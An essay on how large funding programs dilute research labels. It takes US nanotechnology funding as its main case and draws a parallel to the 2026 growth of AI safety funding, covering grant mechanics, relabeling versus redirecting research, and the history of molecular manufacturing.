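# How funding booms dilute research labels, and what that means for AI safety

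## What a research label is and how a grant program gives it value

A research label is a word or phrase, such as "nanotechnology" or "AI safety", that people use to describe, fund and count research. Many labels matter only to specialists, but some become the title of a funding program, which gives scientists who can plausibly use the label access to money that other scientists lack. When a government or foundation puts a large sum behind a label, the amount of research carrying it tends to grow. Part of that growth is new work and part is existing work under a new name, so anyone who wants to know what the money bought has to distinguish between them.

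AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Its funding is rising steeply in 2026, so researchers in neighboring fields have much the same reason to call their work "AI safety" that chemists and physicists had to call theirs "nanotechnology" around 2000. Nanotechnology is the better example for explaining how a grant program gives a label value, because the US government's calls for nanotechnology proposals state their terms in detail.

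### From the call to the renewal

A competitive grant starts with a call for proposals, in which a funder announces a topic, a sum of money and a deadline. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a statement by the agency's acting head, distinguishes "investigator-driven" calls, where scientists choose the question, from directed ones, where NSF sets the objective. A label is most valuable in directed calls because it determines who may apply.

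The wording of the call determines how wide that boundary is. NSF planned to spend about $74 million under *Nanoscale Science and Engineering (NSE)* (2000), its call for fiscal year 2001. The call defined nanotechnology as making materials, devices and systems with new properties by controlling matter "atom by atom, molecule by molecule or at the macromolecular level". The relevant sizes ranged from a fraction of a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) to about 100 nanometers. The call's six research themes had room for quantum computing, water purification, interplanetary dust and the ethics of nanotechnology. Officials also advertised such funding in person. Shaw's *Where the funds are* describes a panel of agency representatives telling scientists at a microbiology conference how many opportunities nanoscience offered.

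The scientist then writes a proposal that sets out the planned work, the team and the budget. The label goes into the title, the summary and the argument for why the work matters. In 2000, applicants also had to identify their proposals as nanotechnology by entering the call's number on the cover sheet, so that NSF staff knew which rules to apply. Staff returned off-topic team proposals without sending them to reviewers. Universities also had to choose among their own faculty, because each could lead no more than four team proposals.

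For peer review, a program officer, who is a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, normally finds at least three outside experts to assess each proposal, according to NSF's guide for applicants. The experts judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its likely benefit to society. For nanotechnology teams, NSF added further criteria, including the potential to advance nanoscale science in one of the six themes, so fit with the label was part of the assessment. A specialist can usually tell whether a project has changed in anything besides its title, but may have no reason to object, since a label broad enough to cover the applicant's work may also cover the reviewer's.

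Review panels also have limited time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, was reviewing more than 35,000 applications in September 2026. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most review meetings will discuss only 30 to 35% of their applications, down from the usual half or so. Every application still gets three written critiques, but for most, no panel will discuss whether the experiments match the stated aims.

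At NSF, reviewers advise a program officer, who recommends which proposals to fund. A top score doesn't guarantee funding, because the officer also weighs the balance of the whole portfolio, including the need to build capacity in "a new and promising research area" and to meet special program objectives. A label that matches one of these aims can therefore lift a proposal above one that reviewers liked better. Program staff at NIH likewise consider scores alongside their institute's priorities (NIH, 2026). At NSF, a division director then gives final scientific approval. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees the power to approve grants across the government. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF backed away in November from a plan to do the same. Approvers without training in a field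 would have to rely more on titles and summaries.

After making awards, a funding agency also uses the label to count its spending. NSF's materials research division counted about $58 million of its fiscal 2001 spending as nanoscale science and engineering. NSF's *Research and Education Highlights, FY 2001* (2001) puts the division's new awards under the nanotechnology competition at only $11.08 million. The division's ordinary programs made another 82 nanoscale awards, worth over $26 million. A project could therefore count toward the nanotechnology total even if its author had never answered a nanotechnology call. This was not improper, because NSF had announced in the call that its regular programs would continue to fund such research.

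Grants end, and scientists have to renew them or apply for new ones. The large nanotechnology centers that NSF planned in 2000 ran for five years and could compete for five more. Team applicants got an extra page per lead investigator to describe what they had achieved with earlier NSF money. An award under a label thus becomes evidence of expertise in the next application, and a laboratory that adopted the label for a single application finds it hard to drop.

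The value of a label to a scientist depends on what other funding is available. NSF reports that lead investigators submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award, and that only 36% of the new investigators who won their first award in 2020 did so on their first attempt. Other funding shrank in 2026. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, put NSF's new awards for the fiscal year at about 6,100, some 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024. One cause was that $1 billion of the agency's $8.8 billion budget was held in a central account that its core programs could not use. An NSF employee said that most of that money was for a program of themed challenges in areas such as advanced materials and AI. The division for the social sciences had made 84 new awards by August, concentrated in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none in sociology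 or archaeology, which gives sociologists a strong reason to look for an AI angle in their work.

### Umbrella terms and the people who gain from them

Some labels join several existing fields under one name for the benefit of funders and policymakers. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call these umbrella terms. They describe a market in which scientists supply proposals, policymakers look for something useful and attractive to fund, and an umbrella term suits both. A minister can use the term to speak of an industrial revolution while chemists continue their existing work. Rip and Voß write that scientists anticipate what is on the policy agenda and adjust their proposals in content "and definitely in terms of terminology".

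A broad label makes more researchers eligible for grants, and it can include work that falls between established disciplines. Universities gain large awards and the prestige that comes with them. SSTI's *NSF Awards $65 Million for Nano Centers* lists six universities, including Harvard, Cornell and Rice, that would share an estimated $65 million over five years.

A research label gives agencies a way to present what they already fund. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, a history of materials research at the US Department of Energy, argues that scientists there in the 1990s treated "nanotechnology" as one of several equally good candidates for reframing their field to suit the politics of the day. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal program that President Clinton announced in 2000, had no budget of its own. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology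 transfer* (2013) explains that the initiative's investment was a tally of what the participating agencies spent. Each agency therefore has a reason to count generously, and politicians get one large figure and one word that covers health, energy and manufacturing.

There is also a serious scientific case for breadth. According to the official account in *Nanotechnology facts*, research managers had noticed that physicists, biologists, chemists and several kinds of engineer were working on connected problems at the same scale, and a common name could bring them together. *Physics Today* credits the initiative with shared facilities and closer cooperation among agencies, but says it is hard to tell which advances would have happened anyway. By 2013, Thomas Kalil, a White House technology policy official, told the magazine that nanotechnology had become "too broad a category" for close collaboration,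 and that the initiative was setting up narrower programs inside it.

People who already worked on the problem the money was meant for have the least to gain from a broad label. It brings more money into their field, but also many more applicants for that money.

### Relabeling, redirecting and fraud

Suppose a chemist at an American university in 2001 studies block copolymers, which are long molecules made of two or more chemically different chains joined end to end. The chains tend to separate, as oil and water do, but the bond between them keeps them from moving far apart, so the material forms a regular pattern of regions, often tens of nanometers across. The chemist wants to learn how that pattern affects the toughness of a plastic. The chemist had already planned three more years of experiments when officials in Washington took an interest in the nanoscale.

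The Department of Energy (2001) has now invited applications on nanoscale science from the materials and chemical sciences. The Foresight Institute's *NSF seeks proposals for nanoscience and engineering program* (2001) announces a new NSF nanotechnology call, which adds manufacturing to the earlier themes and has a deadline of 19 December 2001. The chemist's material has structure at the right scale and consists of macromolecules, a word that appears in NSF's definition.

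Relabeling means describing existing or planned work with a newly funded label without changing the work. The chemist relabels by changing the title from "Phase separation and toughness in block copolymers" to "Self-assembled polymer nanostructures for advanced materials" and leaving the experiments as they were. Every sentence in the new proposal may be true. In MRS Bulletin (2008), Alex King recalled being asked whether nanotechnology was "just the same stuff we were already doing with a new label".

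Redirecting means changing the work itself so that it serves the goal the money was meant for. The chemist could drop the toughness tests and use the pattern as a mold for objects too small to make by ordinary means. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst did this kind of work with NSF support. According to NSF, Mark Tuominen, Thomas Russell and their colleagues made block copolymers form upright cylinders, etched the cylinders out and filled the holes with cobalt. This produced a dense array of magnetic wires, 14 nanometers in diameter, that might be used for data storage. A polymer chemist who switched to that work would need new equipment and new collaborators, and would probably have little to publish for a year or more.

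Plain fraud requires lying about a fact to get or keep the money. The chemist would commit it by submitting microscope images of wires that nobody made, or by hiding that another agency already pays for the same experiments. An enthusiastic title is not fraud, which is partly why relabeling is hard to police. Misconduct investigators look for false statements, and relabeling may not involve any.

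Proposals often mix relabeling with redirecting. The chemist might keep four experiments and add a fifth on nanowires, meaning to expand it if the results are good. The difference between relabeling and redirecting depends on what the chemist would have done without the call, which outsiders rarely observe directly. They can compare the new proposal with the previous one, or look at what the laboratory later published. Laudel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, listing strategies for acquiring resources separately from adapting the content of research.

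Peer review tilts applicants toward relabeling their existing work rather than changing topics. In *Governing Science* (2016), Gläser and Laudel reviewed the field and found that selection favors proposals close to the applicant's previous work, which appears to discourage changes of topic. The evidence comes from a small number of interview studies, so it relies mostly on scientists' accounts of their own behavior. A National Research Council committee that examined the nanotechnology initiative had a similar impression, observing in *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) that proposal funding tends to favor incremental ideas and readily achieved goals. A chemist with ten years of papers on block copolymers and none on magnetic wires will look stronger proposing the old experiments under the new title.

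Whether the work changed is separate from whether it serves the funder's purpose. Core work pursues the goal the funder stated when it funded the label. If the Amherst group had planned its wires before any nanotechnology money existed, putting the new name on them would have been relabeling, but the wires would still have been core work. A chemist can also change direction in good faith and produce something of no use to the program. Whether work counts as core depends heavily on how the funder worded the goal. The toughness experiments may well qualify as they stand if the goal is any new understanding of matter below 100 nanometers, but they don't if it is a new way of building devices.

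### Dilution

Dilution is a fall in the share of labeled work that is core, whether or not the amount of core work rises. In a hypothetical field, 100 projects carry the label, and 60 of them are core. A large program then opens, and some years later 1,000 projects carry the label, of which 200 are core. The core share has dropped from 60% to 20%, although the number of core projects has more than tripled.

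Someone who cares only about solving the field's central problem may be content, because 200 groups now work on it, up from 60. The share of projects that address the problem doesn't measure this growth. If the field had stayed at 100 projects, 60% of them core, that share would be higher, but the field would be doing less than a third as much work on the problem.

The share of core projects matters to everyone who relies on the label. A student who picks 50 projects at random to learn what the field does would have found about 30 core ones before the boom and about 10 after it. A legislator who hears that 1,000 projects are under way, and assumes the old share still holds, will believe that 600 of them address the problem. That is three times the true number, and it could lead the legislator to think the problem is under control. The lower share also raises the funder's cost per core project.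 If every project costs $1 million, that cost rises from $1.67 million to $5 million.

About 16% of the 900 added projects (140) are core, so the growth was less concentrated on the goal than the 20% average suggests. The totals also don't show where the 900 came from. The 760 additions outside the core might be old projects under a new name, or new projects on side questions that the call admitted. Some of the 140 core additions might also be relabeled, in which case the program produced less new core work than the tripling implies. To find out, someone has to read the projects and compare them with what the same people were doing before the money arrived.

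## How researchers fit existing work to a new funding label

When a new funding call comes out, the chemist with the block copolymers can ignore it and look for money elsewhere, relabel experiments the lab had already planned, or redirect the lab's work toward the call's goal. A small model shows which option benefits the chemist most and what a funder would have to change to make a different option the best one.

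### A model of the choice

Let G be the value of the grant to the laboratory. A relabeled proposal wins with probability p1 and costs c1. A redirected one wins with probability p2 and costs c2, which includes learning new methods, running pilot experiments and giving up the papers that the old work would have produced in the meantime. Ignoring the call costs nothing and brings in nothing. On average, relabeling is worth p1G − c1 and redirecting is worth p2G − c2, so redirecting beats relabeling only if

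(p2 − p1)G > c2 − c1

Suppose, for illustration, that the grant is worth $500,000, relabeling costs $5,000 and redirecting costs $60,000. The extra $55,000 is 11% of the grant, so redirecting pays off only if it raises the chance of funding by more than 11 percentage points. If reviewers fund 20% of relabeled proposals and 28% of redirected ones, relabeling yields an average of $95,000 after costs and redirecting yields $80,000. The chemist therefore relabels, even though the reviewers noticed the difference and preferred redirected work. If they funded 35% of redirected proposals, redirecting would yield $115,000 and the chemist would switch.

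On these numbers, relabeling is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of success, so ignoring the call is hard to justify. A laboratory might still ignore it if the laboratory has plenty of other money or expects the label to become an embarrassment.

A larger grant makes redirecting more attractive. At $2 million, reviewers' preference for redirected work has to exceed only 2.75 points. But no grant is large enough if reviewers do not favor redirected work, and Gläser and Laudel's review suggests that they often favor the applicant's familiar work instead. A funder that wants redirection therefore has to both offer more money and help reviewers tell the two kinds of proposal apart.

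The timing of the costs also matters. Suppose either proposal costs $5,000 to write, and the chemist pays the remaining $55,000 cost of redirecting only after winning. If p1 is 20%, redirecting is then worthwhile once p2 passes about 22.5%, a gap of 2.5 points instead of the 11 required in the first version. In practice, a newcomer to magnetic wires probably needs some pilot results to look credible, so the chemist would have to pay part of the cost before the funding decision and might get nothing for it.

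The model also assumes that the laboratory does what its proposal describes, and that a dollar of grant money is worth the same to the chemist whichever experiments it pays for. But many scientists care a lot about which experiments they do. A chemist who would hate to leave the toughness problem has a much higher c2 than you would estimate from the price of equipment.

### Techniques

The easiest way to fit existing work to a new label is to change its title, summary and keywords. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that NIH sorts its awards into more than 300 spending categories using software that mines the title, abstract, statement of public health relevance and specific aims. Rewording those sections can therefore move a project from one category's total to another's without anyone at the agency deciding that it belongs there.

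Writing a new motivating paragraph takes little more effort. The chemist's old proposal opened with plastics that crack, and the new one opens with data storage and the limits of conventional manufacturing. The experiments could contribute to both in some distant way.

Applicants can also add an aim (one of a proposal's numbered objectives), as the chemist might with nanowires. This is relabeling if they never intend to do much work on it, and the beginning of redirection if they do. Reviewers can check how much of the budget and staff time the new aim gets.

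A token collaborator is someone with a record in the newly funded area who lends their name to the proposal and receives a small part of the budget. A collaborator is a token if the experiments would go ahead unchanged without them. Many new collaborators are not tokens. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) summarizes a French study by Carayol and Lanoë, which found that scientists with grants from themed calls broadened their networks of co-authors more than those with grants from open calls.

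After the award, a laboratory can continue its existing work by spending money from one grant on another project. The chemist might win a grant for magnetic wires, hire two students with it and have them spend most of the week testing plastics. According to the Good Science Project, NIH requires grant holders to get approval before changing a project's scope, for example by changing its specific aims. The rule is hard to enforce because the same students, instruments and materials often serve several projects at once. Laudel therefore treats the use of resources as a separate strategy.

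### What scientists and executives say they do

A successfully relabeled proposal looks like any other successful proposal, so much of the evidence comes from interviews. Laudel's 2006 interview study examined how scientists adapt to their funding conditions. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites it among recent work that emphasizes how knowledgeable researchers are in dealing with funders. Older research tended to emphasize the funders' power, and found that scientists in competitive systems adapt their agendas to fit funding programs and avoid risky projects. On the newer view, changes in the proposals an agency receives may reflect skilled writing as much as changes in the science.

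Some researchers admit to exaggerating in the paragraph that motivates their work. Research councils in Britain and Australia used to require applicants to predict how their work would benefit people outside universities. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) reports interviews with 50 academics in the two countries about these impact statements. Interviewees called the projections "illusions" and "made up stories", according to the pair's summary, *Impact sensationalism* (2016). A British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian professor said that anyone too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with the head of department. Others saw no dishonesty in the statements, including an Australian lecturer who described them as good stories that took some imagination.

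These interviews show that scientists can feel pushed to describe a purpose they do not have, especially in theoretical and basic research, where they have the least to say about practical benefits. They do not show how common embellishment is or whether it works. Some of the academics said that impact swayed them when they assessed grants, and others said it did not. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. An impact statement was also a secondary part of the application, whereas in a directed call only researchers whose work fits the label may apply. The British government later decided to drop impact sections from grant applications, as Research Professional News' *What are the implications of UKRI's altered impact strategy?*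 reported.

Interviews are more informative when researchers can check them against what people actually do. For *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives between 2004 and 2006, during the nanotechnology boom. The executives came from 51 firms in North America and northern Europe, all with some reputation for nanotechnology. The researchers then used company documents and patents to establish whether each firm really worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometers, and found that 31 of the 51 did.

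The executives followed one of three strategies. Just over a third claimed the label in their company's name or description. A quarter distanced themselves from it, in some cases asking directories to remove their firm. Almost 40% hedged, using the label with some audiences and avoiding it with others. One chief executive, whom the study calls Halle, presented the company as "Advanced NanoSupply" when a little excitement would help and as "ANS" otherwise.

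| Executives' strategy | Firms with nanotechnology capabilities | Firms without |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the label | 46% | 25% |
| Hedged or disassociated | 54% | 75% |

Among executives at firms without nanotechnology capabilities, 71% overstated their connection to the field by claiming or hedging. A statistical test found no significant relationship between capabilities and strategy, but with so few firms this is weak evidence that none exists, and the claiming rates differed in the expected direction. Still, a customer or investor who relied on the label would often have been wrong. Woolley had earlier found that only 298 of 1,682 firms (about 18%) in five nanotechnology directories had nanotechnology capabilities.

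Access to money was one reason to claim the label. An executive who avoided the label conceded that with investors "the word 'nano' does buy you the entry cost". Many of the executives with real capabilities hedged because they expected the label to lose its value. A quarter of all the executives called the excitement around it "hype". A label can therefore become diluted both because people without the relevant work adopt it and because people with that work stop using it.

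Companies differ from university laboratories because an executive can describe the same work differently to investors and customers, while a scientist has to give specialist reviewers a single description. Granqvist and colleagues also recruited about two-thirds of their firms through referrals, so their percentages do not describe the industry as a whole. And a firm can work below 100 nanometers without doing anything new. One chief executive said his firm had made such products for 50 years, so his use of the label was accurate but still relabeled old work.

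### The price of changing direction

The model's c2 is hard to observe, but economists can infer something about it from which funding calls scientists answer. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses the NIH's "requests for applications", which are directed calls. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health. Myers measured how much of the vocabulary in each call's objectives already appeared in a scientist's published abstracts, then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer each affected the decision to apply. Comparing the two effects shows how much more money it takes to make scientists as willing to apply for less familiar work.

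According to the published article, even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money. In an earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the estimate was a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, for a change of one standard deviation in similarity. The American Council on Science and Health illustrates a modest change with a researcher who moves from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same animal and approach. Applicants for these calls had about a one-in-five chance of winning, so the extra $1 million has an expected value of roughly $200,000 a year to an applicant, more than three times the $60,000 in the invented example.

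Researchers' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how similar their existing work was to the call than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A directed call therefore attracts mostly people who already do similar work, some of whom are the experts the funder hoped to reach.

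Myers's study measured similarity to a funding call from applicants' earlier publications, so they could not raise their scores by rewriting a title. But the study observed who applied and did not test for relabeling. Applicants whose earlier work was less similar to the call may have submitted that work in the call's vocabulary. If many did, getting scientists to change their experiments costs more than the study estimated.

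Researchers' work after winning grants also suggests that they change direction only slightly. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience, comparing those whose funder had set the theme with those who had proposed their own. Recipients of themed grants changed their research interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

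*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) comes closer to separating how researchers describe their work from the work itself, because it compares descriptions of projects funded by European Union and NIH programs with the resulting publications. It found that strategic funding clearly reshaped the portfolio of projects but had a more moderate effect on published research. Relabeling would produce that pattern, but so would honest attempts at new work that turned out to be difficult, which is closer to the study's own explanation.

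### Two comparisons where relabeling leaves a record

Tax records can reveal relabeling. Chen and co-authors studied Chinese firms that could get a tax cut by reporting enough spending on research and development (R&D). Some firms qualified partly by reclassifying other expenses as R&D. If a firm's reported R&D rises while another category falls by the same amount, and total spending stays the same, the firm has probably relabeled existing expenses.

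The Chinese case shows that rewarding a category can increase the reported total more than the activity itself, even when false reporting carries legal risk. We can't use it to estimate how much relabeling to expect in a grant program, because a firm gets its tax cut just by passing a threshold, while a scientist has to persuade reviewers and compete with other applicants. Relabeling is also harder to spot in a laboratory. When a firm relabels expenses, the account they came from shrinks, but retitling a toughness experiment leaves no noticeable gap under "polymer research".

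In the other comparison, US researchers and officials have been removing words from grant descriptions since 2025 because the government disfavors them. In March 2025, NIH guidance told staff to review awards for content on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before releasing money. If an award did not support DEI activities but used related language, staff were to ask for a new version with "the DEI language removed". A federal court struck down the directives that June, but screening continued. Government Executive (2026) reported that an NIH employee had publicized a requirement that grants be found "clean" in a text review before receiving funds.

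Because NIH publishes its award summaries every year, anyone can compare a project's text from one year to the next. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a BMJ study that compared 1,967 such pairs and found that diversity-related words disappeared from abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. To learn what happened to the projects themselves, Xie and colleagues tracked the names of population groups through 37,790 continuing awards and compared the summaries with clinical trial registrations and other records that the review did not cover.

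NIH's count of minority health research changed with the wording of project summaries. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it. Only 15.7% stayed when their summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic group, although these projects kept their funding. Of 50 randomly chosen projects that lost the category, 42 had met its definition the year before, as judged by reviewers who did not know which projects had lost it.

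The edits often went beyond vocabulary. Of 70 projects that had dropped a population's name, reviewers found that 49 had also changed a stated aim, outcome or other element concerning that population, while 20 had changed only the wording. It is much less clear whether the experiments changed. Trials in projects that dropped a name ended early slightly more often than other trials (4.5% against 2.5%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their eligibility criteria also dropped the population more often, in 7 of 45 cases against 5 of 105, but those numbers are small. Xie and colleagues conclude that the edited record alone cannot show whether the research changed.

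In a funding boom, too, the government total for a label can change a lot while the same people receive the same money. The comparison is limited because NIH pressed for changes to awards it had already made, so researchers risked losing grants they held. Deleting a word also requires no expertise, whereas adding a label to win a new grant requires a case that reviewers will accept.

The same data show something closer to a boom in the share of new NIH awards using at least one of the terms that the government later screened for, which rose from 6.4% to 15.8% between fiscal years 2015 and 2024. The rise within individual investigators' work was similar, at 9.7 percentage points, which suggests that the increase came more from people changing how they wrote than from new kinds of researchers arriving. Still, the terms partly reflected the research. In projects whose titles named Black populations,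 the share of Black trial participants was 60 points higher than in projects that did not name them. The difference was 30 points when only the abstract or relevance statement named them, so the title was a better guide to the work. At the time, however, words in the title had less effect on funding.

Pressure over wording can also change what people study. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 scientists and surveyed 82 after critics in Washington attacked their NIH grants. None of the grants lost funding, but about half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grants, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics.

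Economists responded to the 2025 word lists with a similar mix of rewording and changing topics. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined 28,081 working papers, which economists circulate before journal review. At universities that rely more heavily on federal money, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other US universities. About half of that decline came from papers whose main question concerned those topics, so rewording cannot explain all of it. The effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university. Fear of punishment may also affect research differently from hope of a grant, because a scientist can avoid a topic by not starting a paper but needs skills and equipment to take one up.

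### The case for relabeling

Funders change themes faster than many scientific problems can be solved. If the chemist's question about toughness needs fifteen years and a theme lasts five, the laboratory must either abandon the question or describe it three different ways. Particle physicists complained about this in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), a science policy paper from their field's planning exercise. It reports that core research funding in high-energy physics fell $21 million short in real terms from 2016 to 2019 as money went to large projects, which pushed scientists to modify programs and proposals to fit the available funding. The paper counts both rephrasing old programs and switching direction every few years as waste, and proposes that every dollar of new targeted funding come with a dollar of untargeted funding. Scientists would then have less reason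 to disguise basic research as something else.

Researchers may also do better science when they stay in their own field. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of what makes publications influential, suggests that teams could produce less influential research when they move away from their established area. It also endorses the view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. This gives the chemist a reason not to move into magnetic wires, but it is also a reason to fund the people who already make them. Grants for relabeled polymer work leave less money for those people.

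The weak point of this defense is that relabeling protects long-term work whether or not the work is good, because the scientist who benefits also judges whether it deserves protection. If a funder has chosen the theme badly, it cannot learn that from a portfolio that appears to be full of willing applicants. Agencies make the error even harder to see when they present their existing programs under the new name.

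A stronger defense is that the label sometimes changes the work later. Writing a proposal for a directed call takes reading, conversations and at least one idea that fits, and some of this may influence the applicant's later research. Mancuso and Broström tested this on 21 directed calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely scientists' publications resembled the text of each call, before and after, and compared applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than applicants who lost.

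If writing the proposal caused the shift, a chemist who adds a nanowire aim with little conviction may end up pursuing it, even without the grant. But applicants may already have been moving in that direction, and matching on past work cannot entirely rule that out. Because the measure compares texts, a scientist who kept using the call's vocabulary in papers about the old experiments would also appear to have moved toward the topic. Winners shifted no more than unsuccessful applicants, which is awkward for a funder that paid them to change direction.

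## Nanotechnology: how new entrants changed the goal of a field

When thousands of scientists, companies and officials adopt a field's label, they can change what everyone thinks the field's goal is, even though one chemist relabeling a project has little effect. Sociologists call it goal displacement when easier or more widely shared aims replace a field's founding aim as new groups join. Nanotechnology is a good case to study because the people who made the word famous had one specific goal, and they complained in print when others used the word for something else.

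The word "nanotechnology" is older than that goal. The engineer Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for machining that finishes a surface to a precision of less than a nanometer, according to *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011). Jones, a British physicist who has worked in nanotechnology and advised a national funding agency on it, writes that chip makers have since fully achieved what Taniguchi had in mind, but that few people now associate their success with the word.

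### Molecular manufacturing

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, gave the word its second meaning. In 1977, he noticed that living cells run on molecular machines such as the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. He reasoned that if engineers could design machines of that size, those machines could build others. He published the idea in a journal in 1981 and presented it to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called it nanotechnology.

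The goal Drexler described is now usually called molecular manufacturing. He imagined an "assembler", a molecule-sized device that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that a bond formed only there. Repeating this step enough times would put every atom in the product where the designer wanted it. Ordinary factories, by contrast, cut, melt and mix matter in bulk, and chemists let molecules collide in a flask until they react.

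A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything visible, so the plan depended on assemblers that could copy themselves. If each assembler made one copy an hour, a single assembler would become almost 17 million after a day and about 280 trillion after two. In his book, Drexler foresaw this growth bringing great material abundance, the repair of aging cells and the settlement of space, but also the danger of "gray goo", a mass of runaway assemblers that consumes everything on Earth.

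In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for this technology. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a history of the American field from 1986 to 2005, is the best record of what followed. Granqvist also worked on the study of how nanotechnology executives used the label. For the history, she and Laurila interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists in 2006, and read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 news items from the journal *Science*, 327 newspaper stories and the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings. They left out nine other hearings that mentioned "nano" only in passing, for example as a throwaway label for future technology. They rely heavily on the newsletter for the early years, so their account of that period comes mostly from the losing side.

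An early member said that for Foresight's circle, nanotechnology was about "atomically precise construction" and was a body of knowledge that many people shared. The circle was small and consisted mostly of engineers. Its first technical conference, in 1989, was by invitation only. In 1992 Drexler told a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore that molecular manufacturing could be a clean replacement for polluting industry. Most scientists who had heard of the idea thought it was science fiction.

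### A definition by size

The third meaning came from a funder, Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In October 1987 it offered money for projects in nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement in the range of 0.1 to 100 nanometers, with no mention of assemblers. By 1990 Foresight was objecting in its newsletter to this "broader, British meaning". The US initiative is often described as the world's first national program, but that is doubtful because, as Jones points out, the British government began one in 1988.

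In the mid-1990s, US agency staff began talking informally about a common vision for "what became known as nanotechnology", as the National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) puts it. The wording suggests that the agencies shared an interest before they had a settled name for it. They also had a budget problem, since funding for physics, chemistry and engineering was stagnating while Congress was on its way to doubling NIH's budget. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was one way to get elected officials excited about those subjects.

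Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil, two of the initiative's White House advocates, have described how they sold it. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane says they told the science agencies in 1999 that they would fight for requests for more nanoscale money than the budget office had advised. With researchers' help, they chose "grand challenges" that the public could grasp, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. They also argued openly that the money would help revive the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress to raise nanoscale funding from $270 million to $495 million. Congress provided $422 million.

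The initiative defined nanotechnology by new properties as well as size, though people often mention only size. *Nanoscale Science and Engineering at NSF* (Roco, 2011) reproduces the definition that Mihail Roco, the NSF official who did most to organize the initiative, presented at the White House in March 1999. It required work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers and materials or devices with "fundamentally new properties and functions because of their small structure". Lane and Kalil insist that they never meant to fund all research at the nanometer scale, since much of chemistry and physics takes place there.

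Novelty is a matter of judgment, unlike size, which anyone with a microscope can check. The chemist's block copolymers meet the size requirement, but honest reviewers could disagree about whether a plastic's toughness counts as a new property "because of" that pattern. The National Research Council noted in 2002 that the White House budget office had written its own definition to guide agencies in counting their programs.

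The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2015 briefing for Congress, puts spending from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) brings the total to nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. The annual figures below are not adjusted for inflation.

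| Fiscal year | Federal nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|
| 2000, before the initiative | $270 million |
| 2001 | $422 million |
| 2010 | $1.9 billion |
| 2015 (estimate) | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.25 billion |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2.12 billion |
| 2026 (request) | $1.45 billion |

These sums depend on what agencies decide to report. NASA's recent figures include science division activities that it did not report in earlier years. Between 2020 and 2022, a federal agency that develops medical defenses added $4.95 billion in supplemental investments, which the council leaves off its chart of annual funding. The 2026 request would cut NSF's contribution from $404 million to $131 million and raise the military's slightly.

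The initiative's founders also lost sight of one of their aims, which was to correct an imbalance that favored medical research. By 2024, NIH was the largest contributor to the nanotechnology total, with about 34%. This doesn't prove that money moved from physics to medicine, because NIH may have counted more of its existing work as nanotechnology. But a politician who read the total as a measure of support for the physical sciences would have been badly misled.

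### Other names for the same laboratories

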